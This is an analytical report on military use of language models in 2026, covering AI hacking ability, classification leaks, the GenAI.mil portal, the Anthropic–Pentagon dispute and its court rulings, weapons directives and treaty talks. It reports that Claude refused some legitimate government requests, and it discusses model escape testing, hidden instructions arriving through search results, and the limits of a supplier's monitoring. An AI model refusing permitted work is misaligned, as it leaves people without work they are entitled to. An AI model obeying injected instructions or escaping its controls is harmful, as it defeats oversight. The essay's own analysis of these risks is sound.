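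Tests on real products show more limited ability. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, tested the model on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges and 39 percent of the hard ones, up from 14 and 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category.

The low cost may matter as much as the model's skill. If an attacker ran such a model against 1,000 networks at $168 each and succeeded against only 2 percent, the attacker would control 20 networks for $168,000, or $8,400 each. At that price, attackers could target bases that nobody had considered worth a month of a skilled hacker's time.

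For now, the companies that run the strongest models can refuse harmful requests and close accounts. They cannot do this with open-weight models, which Haigh expects to reach similar hacking skill during 2027, based on a gap of four to six months between open models and the leading ones. AISI had warned earlier in the year that its measurement of the gap did not predict whether open models would match the latest advances, so 2027 is a reasonable date to plan for but far from certain.

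### Finding flaws faster than anyone fixes them

By mid-November 2026, researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to the French technology magazine Clubic. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to AI. Attackers still exploit only about 1.4 percent of recorded flaws, but because the total has doubled, defenders must prepare for about twice as many attacks. The rise is partly good news, because the flaws already existed and defenders can repair only the ones they know about.

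Fixing software flaws depends on people as well as language models. The journalist Brian Krebs reported that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone and credited language models for the volume. Elsewhere, the backlog of unfixed flaws is growing. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organisations a restricted model to secure their software. VulnCheck examined the project's public list and counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers. About 4 percent are therefore confirmed as fixed, although the list may not include recent repairs.

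Users must then install the repair. Until they do, an enemy can study the published repair to find out what it fixes and attack systems that lack it. The NCSC now advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours instead of days, but fully testing a weapon's update can take months. AI-assisted repair will therefore probably help modern cloud systems much more than old weapons and command systems.

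Defenders have also had trouble getting the best tools. Models often refuse requests to test whether a flaw can be exploited, because these requests look much the same whether they come from defenders or attackers. In August 2026, OpenAI gave vetted defenders a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that in April the NSA had access to Claude Mythos Preview, but the civilian agency that helps protect other federal networks did not. That was odd, since Salt Typhoon attacked state agencies as well as the Guard.

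AI can also check a network for wrong settings. In July, AISI published a case study on using leading models to do this on its own research platform. Such a search might catch mistakes like the router error in Zero Energy.

### What a model can reveal

Most military files are partly protected by being hard to find. An intruder who opens a shared drive with two million documents may leave before finding the ten that matter. An intruder with a stolen account and a language model connected to that drive could ask which air bases are short of fuel and have the answer in a minute. Honest staff benefit from the same search, so an armed force cannot simply remove it. As a first step, the force can correct the permissions on old files, which often give access to far more people than need it.

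The safeguard described earlier for battlefield platforms, limiting each request to what the user may see, works for files that the software retrieves but not for information that a model learned in training. If an army fine-tuned a model on secret reports, that information would be spread through the model's weights, and no filter could reliably hide one report from one user. An expert quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set* warned that "it's not like you can back away and wipe it clean". This is true of training. A document attached to a question doesn't change the weights, although the software may keep a copy. The safe rule is to classify a model at the level of the most secret text used to train it, and to keep separate models for separate levels.

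Summaries are another way for secrets to leak. If a model combines 40 unclassified reports and one secret one, its summary may contain the secret without the classification label. Software can give each summary the highest classification among its sources, but then one secret report makes the whole summary secret, and an allied pilot who needs information from the other 40 cannot read it.

In October, Deputy Defense Secretary Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to begin testing, within six months, an Air Force AI system that helps classify documents, according to *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026). If the trial succeeds, the system is to become the department's single reference for original classification decisions. The Air Force has said that the people who do this work now make many errors and often over-classify documents, and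 that there is a backlog of about 140 million paper pages.

Josh Wallin, who studies military AI at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, thinks automation could reduce such errors but also make them faster. If a system cleared the whole backlog and wrongly released one page in 1,000, that would be 140,000 pages. Wallin also points out that an enemy can combine harmless documents to deduce a secret. Fuel deliveries, leave cancellations and a hotel booking may together show when a unit will depart. A system that judges each page separately would approve all three for release, and an enemy's language model is well suited to combining them.

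### ChatGPT's months of testing

Work on a military version of ChatGPT for GenAI.mil began in February 2026. In June, an OpenAI official expected it to be ready in early July, but it opened on 31 August, after months of security testing. A former defence official who had taken part in such tests told Tucker that the Defense Information Systems Agency builds the separate environment in which the model runs, and that the NSA then looks for ways an attacker could break in or the model could escape. Checking whether the model could escape looks sensible after the July attack on Hugging Face.

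The delay of about eight weeks suggests that the testers had some power to hold up a popular product, even under an AI strategy that treats testing as an obstacle. But Tucker's article does not explain what caused the delay, and the department has not published the testers' findings.

OpenAI says that data on the GenAI.mil portal stays inside the government environment and does not train its public models, according to Military Times (2026). This addresses the most obvious leak, in which a soldier's question appears in a public model's answer to someone else. It does less to protect the sensitive documents staff can produce inside the portal. Nine writers from the XVIII Airborne Corps used the portal to write a complete operations order for an exercise in six weeks, a job that normally takes a much larger staff six to nine months. Pentagon and OpenAI officials say they don't want to use the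 portal's models for combat, but even an exercise order can reveal how a headquarters would organise a real operation. A portal where staff write many such orders is therefore an attractive target.

BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* describes complaints from some users that the portal adds stored Google search results to its answers by default. Those results could bring in false information or hidden instructions from outside, however well the model is isolated.

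The Navy allows sensitive unclassified information on GenAI.mil but prohibits personal and medical data. By the end of August the portal had more than 1.7 million users across the department. Many of them do administrative work, where almost every form includes names, addresses and medical appointments. Sailors have to remove these details themselves before they upload a document.

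## Who sets the limits: suppliers, armed forces, courts and treaties

Limits on a military language model can come from the supplier's contract, the Pentagon's orders, acts of Congress, the law of war or international agreements. In 2026 the public dispute was about the contract. The Pentagon wanted the right to use Anthropic's Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic insisted on two exceptions. The government then blacklisted the company, and two courts reached opposite results. Neither court had to decide how much access to weapons a language model should have.

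### Anthropic's two exceptions

According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), by January 2026 Anthropic's terms for defence customers permitted analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. During talks in autumn 2025 about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told the company to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses", often called the "all lawful purposes" clause. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 then required the clause in every contract for AI services.

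Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare affected only the fifth degree of access, in which a weapon attacks without a person's approval. Its surveillance ban limited some intelligence work, which is the second degree, depending on whose data a model searched. Neither ban covered the targeting work that US forces reportedly gave Claude in Iran. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg in June that he did not know whether Claude had a role in the Minab school strike, but that such a use would not have crossed the company's red lines. Anthropic's limits therefore did not protect against outdated target records or hurried approvals.

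Amodei gave a different reason for each exception. In emails to Emil Michael, he wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He said he based this judgment on knowledge of how the models fail and did not doubt the department's expertise in running operations. On surveillance, he argued that AI enables kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written for. A better model would weaken the first argument but strengthen the second, because it could piece together more about a person from records the government may lawfully buy.

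The Pentagon replied that elected government decides how the armed forces fight. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, Thayer (2026) similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a military cannot plan properly if the supplier of an essential model reserves control over lawful uses. Neither voters nor Congress can dismiss Amodei, although voters can remove a president and Congress can cut a budget.

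Some critics of military AI share part of this concern. Heidy Khlaaf, who wants generative AI kept out of targeting altogether, told The Intercept in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) that it is worrying when private companies make decisions about war that are the state's responsibility.

The accountability argument is strong on who should command the armed forces but much weaker on what a company must sell. A customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can buy elsewhere, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another model. In February, though, the department had no alternative to Claude on its classified networks, which gave Anthropic's refusal unusual force. The department could have avoided much of this problem by having a second supplier from the start.

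### From a deadline to a blacklist

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a legal finding that lets the government exclude a supplier from defence contracts. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide Claude without restrictions. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, later pointed out that the Act is for companies essential to national security, not for threats to it.

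Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later. Hegseth added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even if the work had nothing to do with defence. On 3 March he made formal determinations under two statutes, and Anthropic received notice the following day. Michael emailed Amodei that day about draft contract language, saying "I think we are very close here."

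Anthropic sued in California and in the federal appeals court in Washington on 9 March. Judge Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures that month in the *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. In April, the Washington court refused to suspend the designation challenged there. It weighed the financial harm to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

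### Two statutes, two results

The courts reached different results largely because Congress had worded the two statutes differently.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 of Title 10, first enacted in the 2011 defence act | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, extracting data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
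| Does the supplier need a hostile motive? | Yes | No, by two votes to one |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: designation upheld |

Lin held that section 3252 covers hidden attacks, such as malicious code, while Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She also found the government's evidence thin. Its whole justification was a four-page memo that Michael wrote one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. Department rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. The government conceded that no statute supported the ban on contractors doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

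Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no proper chance to respond beforehand. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. The case concerned the much broader penalties.

In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read "manipulate" in its ordinary sense. On that reading, Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by training it to decline certain tasks, even if its motives are good. The law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," according to a passage of the opinion quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

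The two courts agreed in part. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) notes that the majority accepted that section 3252 requires a bad motive and that Anthropic had none. But they disagreed on the constitutional question. Lin found retaliation for speech, while the majority found a contract dispute in which Anthropic's public advocacy played no part. According to Mondaq, the majority also treated the department's failure to follow required procedures as harmless.

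Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage", and that Congress was worried about foreign adversaries, not an American company that openly builds in safety restrictions. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her description of the choice a contractor now faces: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

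Her warning seems justified. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* notes that nearly any software company can cut off a customer who does not pay, or change a product through an update. Under the majority's reading, either ability could make the company a supply-chain risk. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether the same would apply to a haulage firm that refused to send unprotected staff into a war zone. Both articles come from lawyers who advise contractors and have reason to stress the danger, but the majority's reading has no obvious limit.

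Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). For now, Lin's injunction blocks the broader measures, but the Pentagon can still exclude Claude from its own contracts. Defence contractors may generally keep using Claude in unrelated work. Steptoe reported that, as of mid-October, the Pentagon had not posted the formal order it needs to apply the exclusion widely.

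### A model that might "fail to engage"

The majority's main factual worry was that Claude might refuse to work during an operation. Katsas wrote that Anthropic could enforce its contract terms through training, so the department reasonably feared that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage".

The court relied on two incidents, but neither is strong evidence for this fear. In the first, Claude refused some requests from a government agency, identified in Lin's order as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, not Claude Gov, the version for national-security customers. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

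Accounts of the second incident differ. Steptoe says the government showed that Anthropic had claimed a possible military operation would break its terms. Lin writes that an Anthropic executive, talking to a software supplier, had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, and that Amodei later confirmed the company had no objection. Claude Gov did not refuse an order in combat in either incident.

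The worry is still reasonable, since nobody can test every request a model might receive. At a hearing in the appeals case, Katsas said that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that government lawyers in California similarly argued that AI models are too large and opaque for the department to evaluate the way it evaluates hardware.

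But these arguments apply to every language model, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its rivals. They also support Anthropic's first exception, because a model too unpredictable to be trusted to fire when ordered might also fire at the wrong target.

The consequences of a refusal depend on how much access the model has. An analyst whose model refuses to summarise a report loses a few minutes and can try another model, but if a model controls a ship's defence against incoming missiles, a refusal could kill the crew. Training the model never to refuse would be a poor remedy, because it would also obey mistaken or forged orders. It is safer to keep the language model out of any function that has to work within seconds, and to let the crew operate the weapon without it.

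### OpenAI's principles and its contract

In February, OpenAI accepted "all lawful uses" for ChatGPT on GenAI.mil after months of deliberation over whether its employees would tolerate the deal, according to *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026). On 27 February, the day of the order against Anthropic, it also signed an agreement for the classified networks, which it announced the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026). On 2 March, OpenAI added that its tools would not be used for domestic surveillance of Americans, even with commercially acquired personal data, and that agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement.

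Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI's principles of 8 July rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and "high-stakes automated decisions". As written, these limits go further than Anthropic's two exceptions. They would cover the fifth degree of access and perhaps some fully automated steps in targeting, though people could disagree about which decisions count as "high-stakes".

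The contract is looser than the July principles. The wording OpenAI published in February allows use for all lawful purposes, and bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. If the department's policy does not require a person to approve each attack, this ban may prohibit very little. OpenAI did not give The Intercept the full text, but The Intercept likewise concludes that the contract permits any use the government considers legal. The July principles do not limit the ban in this way, but a principle on a company's website does not change a signed contract.

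Former officials have also questioned the wording on surveillance. One told The Intercept (2026) in March that the reference to "intentional" surveillance made the limit easy to evade. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, doubted that the contract excluded intelligence agencies, because excluding them would keep OpenAI's tools out of urgent analysis of the war with Iran. Carson co-founded a political group partly funded by Anthropic, so he is not neutral, but he raises a fair practical question.

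The records that The Intercept obtained through its lawsuit also include a contract document with a clause about "OpenAI Mission Models", described as national security models with "minimal refusal rates". A separate paper, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded version of the document. OpenAI says that the clause came from a draft, that it rejected the wording and that the final contract does not contain it. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation within hours and later said that the document was not final.

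This is good evidence that the Pentagon asked for such a model, but it does not prove that OpenAI agreed to provide one. In the later agreement for classified networks, the government blacked out the whole section under the same heading.

A military can have innocent reasons to want fewer refusals. The Intercept found that the public version of ChatGPT declines to rank targets for drone strikes, a sensible response to a stranger but useless to an air force planner. Khlaaf suspects that "minimal refusal" means few or no safeguards. It could also mean that the model answers a cleared officer's questions about weapons but still refuses a request to kill prisoners. Outsiders would need to know which refusals the Pentagon wanted to remove, but the released text does not describe them.

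### What a supplier can enforce after delivery

Once a closed model runs on a classified network, its supplier may have very little control over it. After Anthropic gives Claude Gov to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors, it cannot see staff requests, change the model or shut it down. A monitoring program scores requests for risk but cannot block them, and Anthropic cannot read the scores. The two exceptions were contractual promises that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce.

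Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. The government later backed away from this claim because the deployed model does not change and any replacement must pass the Pentagon's own tests. Anthropic's only remaining influence comes from how it trained the model. A model trained to avoid some tasks may still decline them on a network its makers cannot reach, but this limit is unreliable because the model cannot check whether an "exercise" described in its instructions is a real attack.

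If the Pentagon broke the contract, the company would probably learn of it from a journalist and would then have to prove in court what had happened on a secret system. The company has the most leverage before delivery, when it can refuse to sign, and at renewal, when it can refuse to supply a newer model.

Michael said that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic suggested that the department could call it in real time to ask for an exception to its usage limits. He described this as an "approval role" in military operations. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role beyond the usage limits, but Michael's objection to the phone call is reasonable, because an officer with 12 minutes before a launcher drives away cannot wait for a company to answer.

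OpenAI chose a different arrangement. In answers published with its announcement, it says its limits are more enforceable because its models run only in the cloud, its own safety software stays in place and its security-cleared staff remain involved. A drone that loses its radio link cannot use a model that runs only in the cloud. The model could still direct a drone that stays connected, and the limits would then depend entirely on the safety software and on what OpenAI's staff can see.

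This arrangement also gives OpenAI more power to interrupt military work than Anthropic had. If the appeals court's reading of "manipulate" stands, using that power against the government's wishes could make OpenAI a supply-chain risk too. The ruling therefore gives suppliers a reason to build weaker controls. An armed force that runs an open-weight model on its own machines does not depend on a supplier's safety software.

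### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The department's own main rule, Directive 3000.09, last reissued in January 2023, requires designers to make autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander may exercise enough judgment by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to release a weapon, so a person does not have to approve each attack. What counts as "appropriate" can differ from one weapon to another.

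The directive's firmest requirement is that senior officials review and approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before troops receive them. The reviewers examine, among other things, whether the weapon will work as intended against an enemy who adapts, and whether operators can shut it down. Some weapons are exempt, such as human-supervised systems that defend a ship or base against sudden missile attacks. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need.

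These rules mainly constrain the fifth degree of access, and also the fourth where the weapon is semi-autonomous. They do not cover software that only gives advice, so a model could choose 1,000 targets in a day without triggering a review if people approved the list and crews fired the weapons.

The department enforces the directive itself. One of the officials who review systems before development is the under secretary for research and engineering, currently Emil Michael, whose job also includes speeding up the adoption of AI. This review is better than none, but it is not independent. The secretary can rewrite the directive without asking Congress. Loosening it would immediately loosen contracts that forbid only what department policy forbids, as OpenAI's published wording does.

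If the reviewers approved, the directive could also allow attacks by systems in which AI acts while people monitor it, the kind described in the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine.

### What Congress has done

Congress has mostly asked for information. It requires the Pentagon to report changes to the directive, and the defence act for fiscal year 2025 added annual reports through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon has approved and deployed. The act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of waivers under the directive and to create a team to assess the AI models it uses.

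None of these provisions forbids a particular use. The reports concern autonomous weapons (the fifth degree), while the assessment team could in principle examine models at every degree. Congress can enforce its demands through hearings and the budget, but members can act only on what the department tells them, much of it in secret.

A Senate bill would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report incidents, according to The Vanguard USA. Such a rule could help at all five degrees, since a false intelligence report and a misbehaving agent are both incidents worth studying. To work well, it would also have to cover the military offices that use the models. Anthropic cannot see what users ask Claude Gov to do, so it could not have reported an error like the one that nearly led to the boarding of a Chinese ship.

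Congress could also settle much of the Anthropic dispute. If a statute required a person to approve every lethal attack that a language model directs, an attack without approval would no longer be a "lawful purpose". The Pentagon's own clause would then include the limit in every supplier's contract, and no company would need to insist on it. This would answer the objection that unelected executives set the rules. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses of AI, but Broadband Breakfast points out that it is still unclear which uses the company means.

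### Distinction, proportionality and precaution

The law of war applies to an attack whatever software helps to plan it. Three of its duties matter most here:

- Distinction means that forces may attack combatants and military objects, but not civilians or civilian objects.
- Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage.
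- Precaution requires forces to do what is feasible to verify a target and reduce civilian harm.

The possible missile launcher in the valley is 150 metres from a farmhouse. Distinction requires staff to establish that the object is not a timber lorry. Proportionality requires a commander to weigh the military advantage of destroying the launcher against the likely harm to the people in the farmhouse. Precaution may require checking again with a drone, using a smaller bomb or waiting to attack until the family has left for the fields.

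These duties apply most directly to targeting and attacks, the third to fifth degrees, but they also affect intelligence analysis when a commander relies on it to verify a target. A model may help with the precautions, but the legal duty stays with people. A commander cannot meet that duty by showing that the model's summary omitted the farmhouse.

At the fifth degree, people have to make these judgments in advance. Anews explains that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what, when or where it will strike. If a drone searches the valley for six hours, its commander must be confident before launch that any attack it makes will be lawful, even if a school bus stops beside the launcher in the fifth hour. The International Committee of the Red Cross warns that the effects of such weapons are hard to predict and limit. The United Nations human rights office doubts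 that machines can make the complex assessments the law requires.

This does not make every autonomous weapon unlawful. A commander could limit one to a small area of open sea for ten minutes and let it attack only objects that move like incoming missiles. The weapon would have little to misjudge. A language model choosing among vehicles in a town would have far more to misjudge, because whether a vehicle is a lawful target may depend on who is using it and what is happening nearby.

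States must also consider whether new weapons would be lawful to use, and the Pentagon has its lawyers review them. These reviews are well suited to examining a language model inside a drone, but software that only recommends targets may not count as a weapon. Language models already seem to influence attacks at the third degree, so armed forces could usefully extend the reviews to targeting software.

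Limits on the military use of language models are hard to enforce. An armed force's own lawyers can stop an attack, and its courts can try soldiers who break the law. But international courts have limited reach over the United States, which has not joined the International Criminal Court. The United Nations mission that investigated the Minab strike could not compel the Pentagon to release its own inquiry or prosecute anyone.

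### Two more years in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Most of the discussion takes place in a group of government experts. Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, the experts agreed on elements of a possible set of rules but left open whether the rules should be binding.

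The conference ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The experts instead have two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. The talks failed by the standard of UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026.

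About 100 countries supported binding rules on autonomous weapons, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons works by consensus, so any one of its 128 member states can block a decision. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations but did not get consensus.

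In October, 163 states backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for negotiations. Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, without the consent of every military power. Other states negotiated the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions this way, without the United States or Russia. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could put pressure on countries that stayed out, but it would not bind them. The Geneva process is slower, but if it ever succeeds, the countries that build the most advanced weapons will have accepted the result.

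The Red Cross wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. A language model whose errors nobody can predict might well fall under the first ban. The rules would constrain the fifth degree of access and might affect the fourth, if a person's approval were only a formality. They would mostly not apply to analysis and target lists. Governments would have to enforce any agreement on their own forces, and outsiders would find compliance difficult to check because a software update can remove a drone's need to wait for approval.

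Binding rules alone would also do little about armed groups. The UN human rights office warns that criminals and non-state forces could acquire autonomous weapons that target people unless states prohibit these weapons. A ban could make them harder to buy, but it could not recall open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

### Keeping nuclear launch decisions human

Governments have found it easier to agree about nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed for the first time that people, not AI, should control the decision to use them. The United States, Britain and France had made a broader commitment in 2022, to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use.

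The 2024 statement concerns the decision itself, so it mainly applies to the fifth degree. A language model could still summarise the warning of an incoming attack or draft the list of possible responses. The 2022 wording also covers that advice, though "involvement" might mean only that an officer reads the summary before passing it on. Models in the simulated crises often recommended nuclear threats, so drafting the options deserves as much attention as the launch order.

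In the defence act for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI must not weaken the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decision. The policy carries no penalty, but Congress controls the money for nuclear command systems and could refuse to fund any that breached it.

No outside body can enforce the commitment between Washington and Beijing, which is political and includes no inspections. Inspectors would have trouble even if both sides admitted them, because they would need to examine the most secret software either country owns. Each government still has a strong reason to keep the commitment, since a mistaken launch could bring retaliation against its own cities. That risk does much less to keep an unreliable model away from warning reports, because staff may see the model only as a way to give a president a few more minutes to decide.
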